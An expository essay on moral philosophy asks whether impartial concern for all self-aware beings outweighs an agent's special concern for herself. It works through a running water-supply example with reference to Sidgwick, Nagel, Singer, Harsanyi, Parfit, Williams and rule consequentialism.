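# When impartial concern for all self-aware beings conflicts with the interests of a particular agent

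## The question and the terms it uses

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight a person may give to her own interests when somebody else would benefit more from what she has. Impartialism is the view that equal interests count equally, whoever has them, and that this equality determines what agents ought to do. Most of its opponents agree that nobody matters more than anybody else, but they think an agent may, and on some views must, give extra weight to herself and those close to her. The dispute is part of a wider one between consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their outcomes, and deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong whatever good they do and that people are often free to do less good than they could.

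Take a woman who holds a water supply worth 6 units of well-being to her. If she released it, five other people would gain 2 units each, 10 in all. She came by the supply without wronging anyone, she must keep or release the whole of it, and nobody dies either way. (The units assume that one person's gain is comparable with another's, which is a real assumption but one that both sides usually grant.) People often run together four questions about such a case:

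- Which outcome is better, the one in which she keeps the water or the one in which the five get it?
- Must she release it?
- If she refuses, may the five take it?
- How should a third party with authority over the supply, and no stake in it, divide it?

An act consequentialist, who judges each act directly by whether it produces the best outcome, can answer all of these questions. Ten is more than 6, so the five should have the water, and it makes no difference in principle who moves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) explains that such an agent may not accept a pleasure for herself if she could bring about a slightly larger one for a stranger, or even for an enemy. The woman would therefore have to release the water even if the total for the five were only 6.1.

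Someone who is not an act consequentialist can agree that the outcome with the five drinking is better and still deny that she must bring it about. All this takes is the belief that a ranking of outcomes does not by itself settle every obligation. Thomas Nagel, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* quotes on the point, held that ethics deals with what should happen and also, independently, with what people should or may do. (Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought it evident that a rational being must aim at the general good; Nagel grants that everyone's good is equally important and questions that further step.)

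Whether the five may take the water is a further question, because a duty to help is not necessarily one that others may enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives an argument for this distinction. Suppose A, B and C each have an enforceable duty to aid X, Y and Z. If A could aid them more effectively by coercing B and C, A would have a duty to do so, and thus to use B and C as instruments for other people's benefit. Deontologists who believe in a right against being used find that conclusion unacceptable, and infer that duties to aid give way to the right not to be coerced into performing them. The argument will not persuade someone who already accepts some coercion for good ends, as most supporters of redistributive taxation do. But it shows that "she ought to give it up" and "they may take it" are different claims, and that the second needs its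 own defence.

The third party, an official, has no units of her own at risk, so she cannot appeal to self-concern. Common-sense morality demands impartiality chiefly of people in roles like hers, such as judges, umpires and members of hiring committees. Still, impartiality alone does not tell her what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality gives the example of a father who has repeatedly promised an heirloom to his son Phil, then tosses a coin to choose between Phil and his brother Bill. The toss is impartial, but the father acts wrongly because he ignores Phil's existing claim. An official who looks only at the units makes a similar mistake if the woman has a prior claim to the supply. But if the official is allocating a new spring that nobody holds, the case for the five is much stronger because there is no such claim to ignore.

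### Impartial in what respect, and towards whom

Describing someone as "impartial" is incomplete without saying in what respect and towards which group. On Bernard Gert's analysis, a person is impartial in a certain respect towards a certain group if and only if her actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which members of the group gain or lose from them. A professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee can be impartial among her children in caring for them, and among the job candidates in judging their merits, and still feed her own children before anyone else's. Impartiality in this sense has no moral content, since a serial killer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity is impartial with regard to their occupations.

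One act can also be partial in one respect and impartial in another. Reisner (2008), in *Does Friendship Give Us Non-Derivative Partial Reasons?*, describes a high-diving judge who wants to maximise the well-being of society and so takes points off a wicked diver. She is partial as a judge because she scores on something other than diving, but her motive may be completely impartial.

Impartialism fills in Gert's blanks in a very demanding way. The group is all self-aware beings, including the agent, and the respect is everything she does. Her decisions may depend on how large a gain is, but not on who receives it. The woman with the water could be completely fair among the five, drawing lots for any surplus, and still fail this test because she is not impartial between herself and them.

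Brad Hooker distinguishes three levels at which impartiality can operate. People can apply rules impartially, use impartial benevolence as a direct guide to what to do, or assess the content of the rules themselves from an impartial standpoint. Suppose the local rule is that whoever holds a well may keep it. An arbiter applies the rule impartially if she enforces it for the woman exactly as she would for any of the five. If the woman uses impartial benevolence as a direct guide, she should open the tap. Assessing the rule means asking whether everyone's interests, counted equally, favour it. The answer could well be yes, for instance because people look after a supply they can rely on keeping.

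In later work Hooker argued that Gert's kind of impartial treatment is often not a moral requirement and is sometimes wrong. Parents should favour their own children, and people can apply a rule that tells them to do so fairly or unfairly. On his account, an agent fails to apply a rule impartially only when partiality at least sometimes guides her in ways that conflict with the distinctions the rule treats as pivotal. So an impartialist who applies impartiality when justifying rules may conclude that the woman can keep her water. This impartialist and a convinced partialist would still explain the permission differently. The impartialist bases it on equal concern for everyone, so it lapses if the rule stops serving everyone. The partialist thinks that some partiality is admirable in itself and does not reduce to anything impartial.

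### Reasons, prerogatives and restrictions

Suppose that phoning a friend would make her happy. If your reason to call is that the call would make someone happy, then it is incidental that she is your friend, and you would have as much reason to phone a stranger whom a call would please as much. That reason is agent-neutral: it makes no reference back to the person who has it. If your reason is that the call would make *your friend* happy, it is agent-relative. Nagel put the difference in terms of the general principle behind each reason, where *p* stands for any person and *A* for any act or event:

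- Agent-neutral: if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- Agent-relative: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Only the second principle mentions *p* in its condition. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, called a theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. In the water case, a purely agent-neutral theory gives all six people the single aim of getting the water to the five. A theory with agent-relative reasons can give the woman an aim that none of the others shares.

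The principle behind an agent-relative reason holds for every *p*, so acting on such a reason does not mean making an exception of oneself. If the woman may care specially about her 6 units because they are hers, each of the five may care specially about his 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology treats agent-relative reasons as no less objective than agent-neutral ones. The fact that a child is yours can be a reason for you whether or not it moves you.

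A prerogative is a permission to give one's own interests more weight than they have impartially. Lange's everyday example, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, is a person who keeps playing the drums as a hobby although she could spend the time on something better from an impartial point of view. Lange, who calls such permissions "options", suggests that you might be free to take one unit of happiness for yourself instead of giving five to a stranger, which amounts to counting your own good at least five times over. The woman needs only a fairly modest prerogative. Her 6 units match the others' 10 if she counts her own well-being at five-thirds of its impartial weight, or about 1.7 times (assuming that five gains of 2 weigh the same as one gain of 10, which not everyone accepts). The same prerogative would not be enough if the others stood to gain much more.

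Prerogatives leave the choice open, so the woman does nothing wrong if she releases the water. Partiality towards other people can be required. Lange calls requirements to favour someone because of a special relationship "associative duties", such as parents' duty to take particular care of their own children. He notes that most people think partiality towards oneself is only ever permitted. If the 6 units would go to the woman's child, it is no longer obvious that she is free to give them away.

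A restriction is a prohibition on treating others in certain ways even when doing so would produce more good. For example, a deontologist holds that I may not steal even if my theft is the only way to prevent several other thefts. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, add that these prohibitions do not stem from special relationships, so they protect strangers as much as friends. They also note that some deontologists treat a restriction as absolute, while others allow breaking it when that is the only way to avoid a catastrophe. The water case involves nothing close to a catastrophe.

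The woman needs both a prerogative and a restriction, because her prerogative explains why she may keep the water but not why the five must leave it alone. If each of them has a prerogative too, prerogatives alone would let them all try to take it, and only a restriction on taking protects her.

The strength of that protection depends on details the example has not yet specified. One influential version of the right against being used covers a person's body, labour and talents, but not resources that would exist without her. If she dug the well, taking the water would mean using her labour. If the water rises naturally on the land where she lives, taking it does not violate this right, and she needs a theory of property to object. The details also affect how to judge her own conduct, since many deontologists distinguish doing harm from failing to prevent it. Keeping a well to oneself looks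 like a failure to help, but if she had dammed a stream that used to reach the five, keeping the water would look much more like taking it from them.

### Who counts as self-aware

Sentient beings can feel, and self-aware beings are also conscious of themselves as existing over time. This idea of self-awareness owes a great deal to John Locke. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he defines a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that "can consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". He distinguished being a person from being human. People would still call a creature of human shape a man, he wrote, even if it never had more reason than a cat, and they would call a parrot that could philosophise a very intelligent parrot. What a self is made of did not matter to him. He also held that a self is capable of happiness or misery,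 and so is concerned for itself as far as its consciousness extends. This bears directly on the woman's side of the dispute, because a being that can foresee its own thirst next month has a stake in keeping the water, unlike a being that lives entirely in the present.

"Self-aware" has to refer to a capacity, because sleeping adults are not reflecting on anything (Locke worried about this). Even so, the term excludes many beings. In *Killing and Equality*, McMahan judges that most animals are not self-conscious at all and that the rest are so only in a rudimentary way. Newborn infants are also excluded, as are some people with very severe cognitive disabilities. Sentience includes all of these beings, provided they can feel, and excludes plants and anything else without experience.

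Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher best known for *Animal Liberation* (1975), uses both boundaries for different purposes. According to The Sun Magazine, he holds that suffering matters equally whoever suffers, but that a decision to kill should depend on a being's level of self-awareness and capacity to enjoy life, not its species. On this view, a healthy chimpanzee might have more right to live than a severely disabled human infant. Singer also uses the distinction when asking whether one being can replace another without loss. Anyone who finds the comparison with the infant intolerable has reason to look for another boundary, and some philosophers propose membership of a species whose typical members are self-aware.

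These boundaries depend on the notion of moral status, the standing by which a being's interests matter for its own sake. Philosophers commonly hold that full moral status creates a strong presumption against interfering with a being, a weaker reason to aid it, and a reason to treat it fairly when distributing goods. In the water case, the presumption against interference bears on whether the five may seize the supply, the reason to aid on whether the woman must release it, and fairness on how the official should divide it. Some hold that moral status comes in degrees, so that self-awareness raises a being's standing. On the view attributed to Singer, self-awareness instead changes what a being loses by dying, while equal suffering counts equally whether or not the being is self-aware. All six people in the example are self-aware, so none of them can defend a claim to the water by denying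 that the others count.

The "particular agent" can also be a group. Suppose the woman is replaced by a town, with the 6 units of benefit spread among its residents, and the five are residents of neighbouring towns. The council can be wholly impartial among its own residents and partial against outsiders, just as the professor is with her children. A councillor who gains nothing from the water herself may still vote to keep it. Her reason is agent-relative because it refers to *her* town, but it is not selfish. She may well have less freedom than the woman to be generous, since the water belongs to other people. Lange mentions fellow members of one's species as possible objects of associative duties, at the far end of a list that starts with children and parents. But a species is harder to treat as an agent than a town is, because it has no council and makes no decisions. Any claim about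 what humanity may keep for itself therefore has to be about what particular people or governments may do on its behalf.

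## The case for counting everyone's interests equally

Someone who thinks the woman must release her water has to defend two claims. The first is that the good of the five matters just as much as hers. The second is that she therefore ought to do what produces the larger total good. Sidgwick stated these as separate principles, and later impartialists have mostly tried to strengthen one or the other.

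### Sidgwick's two principles

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, looked for moral principles as evident as mathematical axioms, and he discarded most of the candidates. "Give every man his own" sounds informative, for example, until one notices that a man's "own" can only mean whatever it is right for him to have. Two of the principles he kept matter here:

- From "the point of view of the Universe", nobody's good is more important than anybody else's, unless there are special grounds for expecting more good in one case than in the other.
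- A rational being ought to aim at good in general, as far as her efforts can reach, and not only at some part of it.

From these he deduced a maxim of benevolence, which holds that each person is morally bound to care about anyone else's good as much as her own, except where she judges it to be smaller or is less sure that she knows what it is or can bring it about.

Sidgwick also found it evident that we should aim at good in general, which does not follow from the claim that everyone's good is equally important. He connected the two claims by treating good as a whole made up of parts. He had argued that one person's good is such a whole, with its parts spread over her life, and that a mere difference in time gives her no reason to care more about one part than another. He then constructed universal good in the same way, from the goods of all human or sentient individuals. Suppose the woman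 could get 6 units from the water today or, just as certainly, 10 units next month. Taking the 6 only because they come sooner would be imprudent. On Sidgwick's view, she makes the same kind of mistake if five others could have 10 units and she takes 6 for herself only because they are hers.

The obvious reply is that a woman who waits a month gets the 10 units herself, whereas a woman who releases the water gets nothing back. The political philosopher John Rawls had this in mind when he complained that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. Sidgwick had a partial answer, which was to ask why, if Hume was right that a self is only a series of feelings, one part of the series should care more about a later part than about somebody else's feelings. He did not pursue this, and it doesn't answer people who think a self is more than a series.

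Paytas (2015), in *Bound to Aim at Good Generally*, defends Sidgwick's conclusion but lists three problems with the deduction. First, an egoist can accept both principles and insist that "good" always means good for a particular person. Sidgwick conceded that he had no argument against an egoist who claims only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. Second, partiality towards loved ones may itself be part of the good, so anyone aiming at good in general would have to promote it. Third, Roger Crisp and Derek Parfit, who share much of Sidgwick's method, agree that everyone's welfare is part of universal good but deny that a person must aim at all of it equally, because they think her reasons also depend on how she is related to the good in question.

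Paytas believes he can answer all three. The disagreement with Crisp and Parfit still looks the most damaging, because Sidgwick's evidence for the principle was that it seems true on careful reflection, and two sympathetic philosophers have reflected carefully and rejected it.

Even if the deduction succeeded, it would prove less than some impartialists want. Sidgwick pointed out that it establishes benevolence as one moral axiom, but not as the only one or the highest. Someone who also thinks promises bind regardless of their results could accept the maxim of benevolence and still tell the woman to keep water she has promised to store for a neighbour. To reach utilitarianism, Sidgwick had to argue separately that rules about promising and truth-telling derive their authority from a more basic principle, and that happiness is the only thing good in itself.

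### Why anyone's pain matters

Nagel argues for the claim about value without relying on a point of view of the universe. In lectures published by The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), he imagines a man in hospital with severe burns. The man understands why his own pain is a reason for him to take a painkiller, and why his neighbour's pain is a reason for the neighbour to take one. But he asks how the neighbour's pain could give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and that gives the man a reason to want it relieved.

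The example raises a choice between three views of pain: that it is not bad at all, that it is bad only for the person who has it, or that it is simply bad. Nagel thinks hardly anyone can believe the first, since it would mean that nobody has a reason to keep his hand off a hot stove. The second implies that a man with a headache has a reason to take an aspirin, but that, looking at the matter from outside, there is no reason for him to have one. Nagel calls this unreasonable, though he does not claim it is contradictory. He admits that he finds the opposite so evident that he has trouble finding anything more certain to support it.

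Pain is also the best case for his argument. People do not decide to want their pain to stop, so the wish expresses nothing peculiar to them. Nagel contrasts this with wanting to run twenty-six miles without stopping, which he says he can understand only from within a value system alien to him. So if the woman's 6 units are relief from thirst, the five have a reason to care about them, just as she has a reason to care about their 2 units each. If she wants the water for an ornamental lake she has dreamed of all her life, it is less clear how much her 6 units should matter to anyone else.

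Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests holds that somebody deciding what to do should give the same weight to similar interests of any kind, not only interests in avoiding pain, whoever has them. Giving interests equal weight can mean treating people unequally. If one patient has a scorched hand, another has burns over half his body and there is a single dose of painkiller, the second patient should get it. The principle also implies that a being able to gain far more from a scarce resource than any human could would have the best claim to it, which many people regard as an objection.

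William Godwin, the eighteenth-century radical, took equal consideration further than most readers can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his case of a burning building from which a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon or a chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, because thousands of people will benefit from the book he is about to write. He would do the same if the chambermaid were his own wife or mother, and he asked what magic there was in the word "my" to change the answer. He counted the readers' interests along with those of the two people in the building, and did not think that Fénelon matters more in himself. A critic can still ask whether the chambermaid has received equal consideration when the rescuer leaves her to die to benefit Fénelon's readers.

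Singer defends the principle partly on conceptual grounds. In a later postscript to his famine article (discussed below), he denies that people may give their own interests extra weight simply because they are theirs. He argues that some element of impartiality or universalizability is part of the concept of a moral judgment. Roughly, a judgment is universalizable if the person making it would apply it to anyone in the same position. This argument looks weaker than Nagel's, because agent-relative principles, as noted earlier, also hold for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on an undemanding reading even a sincere racist's judgments can be universalizable, and that most moral philosophers doubt that a purely formal requirement can yield anything as strong as consequentialist impartiality.

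### The drowning child

Singer's best-known argument was meant to persuade people who are not utilitarians. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, was writing about East Bengal in November 1971, when a cyclone, a civil war and constant poverty had left at least nine million people destitute. Keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors had so far given about £65 million. His argument runs as follows:

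1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. People who can stop something bad from happening ought to do so, if it costs nothing of comparable moral importance.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering by giving money, and much of what they would give up is not of comparable importance.
4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong to keep it.

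Singer's costs of comparable importance include causing something else that is just as bad, doing something wrong in itself, and failing to promote a comparable good. They are not limited to losses of well-being. A person who believes that stealing is wrong in itself can therefore accept the second premise and still refuse to steal in order to give.

Singer thinks the strong version of the premise above is correct, but says a moderate version is enough for his practical purposes. On the moderate version, people ought to prevent something *very* bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He gives the example of a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The man ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant and the child's death would be very bad.

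Singer then argues that the man's obligation to save the child in the pond does not depend on the child being close by or on the man being the only person there. Distance can affect how well a person can help, but relief organisations could direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as well as a donor could get it to somebody on her own block. If other people were standing round the pond doing nothing, the man would still have to go in. A donor might object that £5 from everyone in her position would be enough, so she owes only £5. Singer replies that this would follow if everyone else were giving £5, but they are not.

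If the units measure relief from serious thirst, the two versions lead to different conclusions about the water. A loss of 6 units is surely morally significant, so the moderate version lets the woman keep her supply. Singer says that the strong version would require people to keep giving until giving more would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. The woman would lose 6 units to relieve 10, so she would have to release the water, provided that five losses of 2 are together worse than her loss of 6. If the five are already comfortable and the 2 units are extra pleasure, neither version applies, because both concern preventing bad things. Singer allows that making people as happy as one can may be good but not required.

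Almost everyone agrees that a man should wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if he muddies his clothes. This agreement is good evidence for some duty to help strangers when the sacrifice is small, but it does not show that the man's good and the child's should have equal weight in his decision. Suppose the child's death would be a loss of 1,000 units and the muddy clothes a loss of 1. Even a man who gives his own good a hundred times its impartial weight must still wade in. Singer relies on the principle of equal consideration to move from the moderate version to the strong one, and his critic John Arthur, who thinks people may favour their own interests, can reject that step.

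### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi tried to derive impartial concern from self-interested choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his "equiprobability model", in which a person chooses between social systems assuming she is equally likely to occupy any position in them. In the water case, she would choose as if she had a one-in-six chance of being each of the six people.

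If the holder keeps the water, the chooser has one chance in six of getting 6 units and five chances of getting nothing. Her expected gain is 6/6 = 1 unit. If the holder releases it, she has five chances in six of getting 2 units, and her expected gain is 10/6, or about 1.67. She does better, on average, if the holder releases the water. In general, when *n* people would have well-being *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *uₙ*, her expected well-being is

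(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₙ*) / *n*,

which is simply the average. As long as the number of people stays the same, the option with the highest average also has the highest total. The chooser need not be benevolent at all. She wants the best prospects for herself, and because she could turn out to be anyone, she ends up ranking the options as a utilitarian would.

The result depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that one person's units are comparable with another's. If they are not, doubling every number on the woman's scale describes her just as accurately. Keeping the water then gives an expected 12/6 = 2 units, which is more than 1.67, so the answer changes even though nothing in anyone's life is different. The comparison only has to cover the sizes of gains and losses, not whose life is better overall, because adding a constant to one person's scale adds the same amount to both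 options.

The chances must also be equal. Let *p* be the probability of being the woman, with the rest divided evenly among the five. Keeping the water gives 6*p* and releasing it gives 2(1 − *p*), so keeping is better whenever *p* is above one quarter. With equal chances, *p* is one sixth and releasing is better. A chooser who thought she was fairly likely to be the woman would therefore want her to keep the water, so the impartiality of the choice depends heavily on the assumption of equal chances.

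Expected utility is a more controversial assumption. It requires the chooser to rank gambles by the average well-being they produce. A chooser who loved risk might instead value each gain by its square, and so prefer keeping the water (36/6 = 6) to releasing it (20/6, about 3.3). Caution can also change the answer, depending on how well off people are to start with. Suppose the woman is at level 0 without the water and 6 with it, while the five are at 10 without it and 12 with it. Releasing still has the higher average, 10 against about 9.3. But a chooser who cares most about the worst position she might end up in will prefer keeping, which raises that position from 0 to 6. Like Harsanyi, Rawls saw value in imagining people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he disagreed about what a rational person would then choose. He thought they would guarantee everyone basic liberties and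 then accept inequalities only where these benefited the worst off.

Finally, somebody has to decide who is in the lottery. If it includes only the woman, she keeps the water. If it also includes ten animals that live around her pool and would each lose 1 unit if she drained it, keeping gives 16/16 = 1 and releasing gives 10/16, about 0.63, so the answer reverses. Harsanyi's method cannot settle whether the animals belong in the lottery. Amartya Sen draws a relevant distinction between closed impartiality, which extends only to a fixed group, and open impartiality, which also takes account of people outside it. If the choice affects how many people will exist, the average and the total can favour different options, and it is unclear what it means to have a chance of being somebody who may never be born.

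Even if all these assumptions hold, the woman still knows who she is, and she can ask why she should act on a choice she would have made without that knowledge. Harsanyi's argument is a good account of what impartial concern recommends, but anyone who doubts that the woman must be impartial between herself and the five will also doubt that she must ignore which of the six she is.

### Whether the impersonal standpoint should govern action

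Nagel once thought logic could show that each of us should care about everyone else's life as much as our own. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Reflections of a Moral Realist*, he tried to demonstrate this in his first major book, *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), where he argued that somebody who does not care in this way fails to see herself as merely one person among others. His later work is more cautious. In a 2023 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants Sidgwick's first principle but asks whether the impersonal viewpoint should dominate practical reasoning, or whether the fact that "we each have our own life to live" is also fundamental to human rationality.

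The question matters because someone looking at people impersonally can still find reasons that are not impersonal. An observer with no stake in the water can see that it would be better if the five had it. She can also see that the woman has her own life to run, and conclude that this gives the woman a reason the observer does not share. In his Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Nagel says that a person's decision should not conflict with what she could judge, from outside, that someone in her position ought to do, but that she need not reach it in the same way. On this view, the detached standpoint limits the personal one without replacing it. In *Equality and partiality*, Nagel (1991) places the same division inside each individual and treats finding an acceptable way to integrate the two standpoints as the central problem of political theory.

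Sidgwick's principle is also ambiguous. He wrote that he was bound "as a rational being" to aim at good generally, which suggests that anyone who does otherwise is being unreasonable. But he may have meant only that people are morally bound to do so. On the second reading, the woman could have a moral duty to release the water and still have good non-moral reasons to keep it, which would leave open whether the duty outweighs those reasons.

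An impartialist can reply with Godwin's question about the word "my". If the woman's 6 units are no more important than anyone else's, it is hard to say what justifies giving them extra weight, and doing so may just be a bias she finds natural. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, go further and use evolutionary accounts of morality to argue that the conflict between self-interest and benevolence should be resolved in favour of impartiality. Nagel has not proved that the personal standpoint has independent authority, but his question does show that a person can accept everything Sidgwick says about the universe and still need another reason before she opens the tap.

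### How much morality may demand

Many critics reject strict impartialism because it asks too much. A parent who followed it could not feed her own children if hungrier strangers would get more good from the food. Singer accepts that, as the world is, his principle would require people to work full time to relieve great suffering, with allowances for exhaustion, which makes them less effective. The strong version of the principle would also require them to give until they were nearly as poor as the refugees they were helping. The philosopher James Griffin thinks such demands cannot be duties. He argues that if "ought" implies "can", no one can be required to do what a normal human being could not be motivated to do.

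Singer replies that morality may simply be demanding. Most people are self-interested to some degree and will not do all that they ought to do, but this is no evidence against the duty. He also thinks that what people can bring themselves to do depends on the standards around them. Giving half of one's income sounds absurd where giving 5 percent counts as very generous, but it might sound stingy in a society that let nobody have more than enough while others went short. He also quotes Thomas Aquinas, who was not a radical and held that whatever a man has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor.

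This is a reasonable answer to Griffin, since nobody knows where the limits of human motivation are. It is less effective against someone who finds the conclusion unbelievable. Singer asks his readers to trust their reaction to the pond, but to distrust their reaction when the same principle would require them to give up most of what they own. He needs a reason for treating the two reactions differently, and it is not enough that one of them conflicts with his principle.

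A different reply is that the demandingness objection counts only some of the losses. If morality requires the woman to release the water, she goes without 6 units, and if it lets her keep it, the five go without 10. People call only the first arrangement demanding, although the second leaves people with the larger loss. In Bengal, the refugees likewise went without the £399 million that donors had not given. A defender of prerogatives will answer that a demand is something morality requires a person to do, and that it requires nothing of the five, who merely go without help. That distinction is real, but relying on it assumes that imposing a loss on an agent is harder to justify than leaving a stranger with one, which is a large part of what the impartialist disputes. So the objection probably adds less to the case against impartialism than its popularity suggests.

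Other consequentialists, including David Brink, accept the heavy demands but deny that moral reasons always override other reasons. On this view, the woman might act wrongly but not unreasonably by keeping the water. This makes the demands easier to bear, but it requires giving up the stronger reading of Sidgwick's principle.

### Rules that leave room for partiality

Impartialists can also argue that a world in which people look after themselves and those close to them is often better for everyone. Sidgwick thought that each person should in practice concern herself mainly with a limited number of people, even when aiming at universal good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes more recent versions of this argument. Peter Railton's "sophisticated" consequentialist rarely thinks about the general good when deciding what to do, because people who constantly calculate it tend to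 promote it less well. Frank Jackson argues that a dedicated consequentialist will usually achieve most by concentrating on a small group. In both cases partiality is a way to produce good results, so it does not permit the woman to keep the water when she knows that releasing it would be better, all things considered.

Rule consequentialism gives her more. It holds that an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general adoption would do the most good, even if breaking one of them would do more good in a particular case. Suppose that people maintain every well if they may keep what it yields, and that each well is then worth 6 units to its holder. Under a rule requiring holders to give way whenever others would gain more, a working well is worth 10 units, but people maintain only a fraction *q* of the wells. The average value per well is then 10*q*, so the rule that lets holders keep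 their water is better whenever *q* is below 0.6. Harsanyi's chooser, who picks between social systems, would then vote for that rule, and would have no grounds for complaint if she turned out to be one of the five.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism can reach a similar result without adding up benefits. On his account, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any system of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Each person living under a rule must be able to reasonably accept it, and people who care about their own projects may all accept a rule that leaves them some room to pursue those projects.

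Act consequentialists find rule consequentialism unstable. They ask why anyone should follow a rule that is justified by the good it does when everyone can see that following it will do harm. Rule consequentialists may answer that people who make exceptions whenever an exception looks beneficial do not really have a rule, and that others cannot rely on them. But in giving this answer they accept that each agent should aim to keep the rules herself, rather than to produce the most good. That aim is agent-relative, which is why the encyclopedia groups rule consequentialism with deontology in its discussion of impartiality.

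How much partiality the best rules allow is largely an empirical question. Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson both argued that a moral code must not demand too much more than ordinary people can manage, or they will stop complying with any of it. Singer doubts that asking for more generosity would make people more willing to murder. He also notes that their argument concerns only what to require of others, so a woman who knows she can give more cannot excuse herself by saying that most people are unable to.

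Singer accepts in his postscript that it may normally be better for everyone if each person is mainly responsible for her own life. He treats this as a secondary principle, derived from the question of how a society can best order its affairs given the limits of human altruism, and he thinks the extreme evil of starvation overrides it. Nobody is starving in the water example, so this principle might let the woman keep her supply, but it would not if the five were dying of thirst and she was not.

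## The case for an agent's special concern for itself

The rules described above let the woman keep her water only because people in general do better when holders can count on keeping what they have. Believers in agent-relative reasons think she has a case for keeping it that does not depend on this general benefit. The boldest of them claim that she has no reason at all to release the water, while more modest believers claim only that she may keep it as long as the others do not lose too much.

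### Rational egoism and Sidgwick's dualism

Rational egoism is the view that each person has ultimate reason to pursue only her own good. An egoist can help people when helping makes her own life go better, but their good alone gives her no reason to help. On this view, the woman should keep the water and gain her 6 units whether the five would gain 10 or 10,000, and she acts irrationally if she gives it up for nothing in return.

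Sidgwick was not an egoist, but he did not think he could refute egoism. Paytas quotes the principle Sidgwick set against benevolence, that it is irrational for a person to give up her own happiness for the sake of anything else. Sidgwick found this principle as well justified as benevolence because lives are separate. He argued that the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental, so a person is concerned with the quality of her own existence in a way that she is not concerned with anyone else's. When the woman releases the water, no one experiences the net gain of 4 units, because no one lives all six lives.

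Duty and self-interest often conflict, and Sidgwick could find no higher principle to settle the matter. He called the result a "Dualism of the Practical Reason". When the two diverge, he concluded, reason stops being a motive on either side, and the stronger non-rational impulse determines what a person does. A God who rewarded benevolence would reconcile them, but Sidgwick did not think ethics could establish that such a God exists.

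Paytas traces the difficulty to the egoist's claim that good is always good *for* someone, which Sidgwick found as plausible as the alternative. Sidgwick would have stood by his impartial conclusion if he had been sure that each person's good is part of a universal good that everyone has reason to promote. Nagel's example of the burn patient gives some support to this universal view, since it is hard to believe that a stranger's agony matters only to the stranger. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also argue against the egoist principle, on evolutionary grounds.

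Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), builds on Sidgwick's question about why a person should care specially about her own future. The egoist favors herself over other people but gives equal weight to every time in her own life, and Parfit thinks this combination is hard to defend. The egoist can answer that the person who enjoys next year's pleasure will still be her. But then she is assuming that personal identity matters, which her critics dispute.

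I think these replies weaken egoism considerably, but they do less to weaken the thought that led Sidgwick to take it seriously. Even if everyone's good gives everyone some reason, it may not give everyone equal reason. Parfit and Crisp take this view, and Russ Shafer-Landau, whom Paytas quotes as an opponent, calls the extra weight of one's own interests "a basic, fundamental element in any plausible ethical view".

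Egoism is also a poor defence of the woman's position. If egoism is true, it also applies to the five, so each of them has ultimate reason to take the water whenever he can at little risk to himself. Egoism therefore gives her a reason to guard the well, but no grounds for complaint if they get past her and take the water.

### Integrity and the projects people live by

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended special concern without appealing to egoistic self-interest. In one of his best-known cases, George, who opposes weapons of mass destruction, is offered a job making them. If he refuses, his family will be poor, and the job will go to someone who would do more harm. A utilitarian, weighing these consequences, would tell him to take the job.

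A utilitarian can count how miserable the job would make George, but Williams thought that George has already lost the argument once he agrees to treat his convictions as one more thing to be weighed. Utilitarianism requires him to act on the total of all the satisfactions he can affect, and other people's projects largely determine that total. If the rival candidate were lazy and incompetent, the same reasoning could require George to turn the job down. His opposition to the weapons hardly affects the result, except as a source of discomfort. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the wholeness of a person whose actions come from his own commitments, rather than honesty.

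The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that George's case is about how utilitarians reach their answers, though readers often mistake it for a counterexample in which utilitarianism gives the wrong answer. In a companion case, Jim must kill one villager to stop someone else killing twenty. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is right about what Jim should do, but objects that the utilitarian's reasoning gives no importance to the difference between what Jim does and what other people do.

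Williams had in mind deep commitments, or "ground projects", which Lange describes as parts of a person's identity that give her life meaning and involve sustained activity, unlike passing wants. If the woman uses her water for long baths, giving them up would be unpleasant but would not alienate her from anything she lives by. But if she has spent thirty years restoring a marsh that the water feeds, telling her that the sum has come out at 10 seems badly inadequate. So the objection supports giving special weight to some of her interests, but much less clearly to all of them.

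This argument does not show that her projects must always win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics are likely to say Williams overstates his case, because ordinary people ask "How would you like it?" without trying to see the world from no particular point of view. Someone who can ask that question about the five can sometimes conclude that even the marsh should give way.

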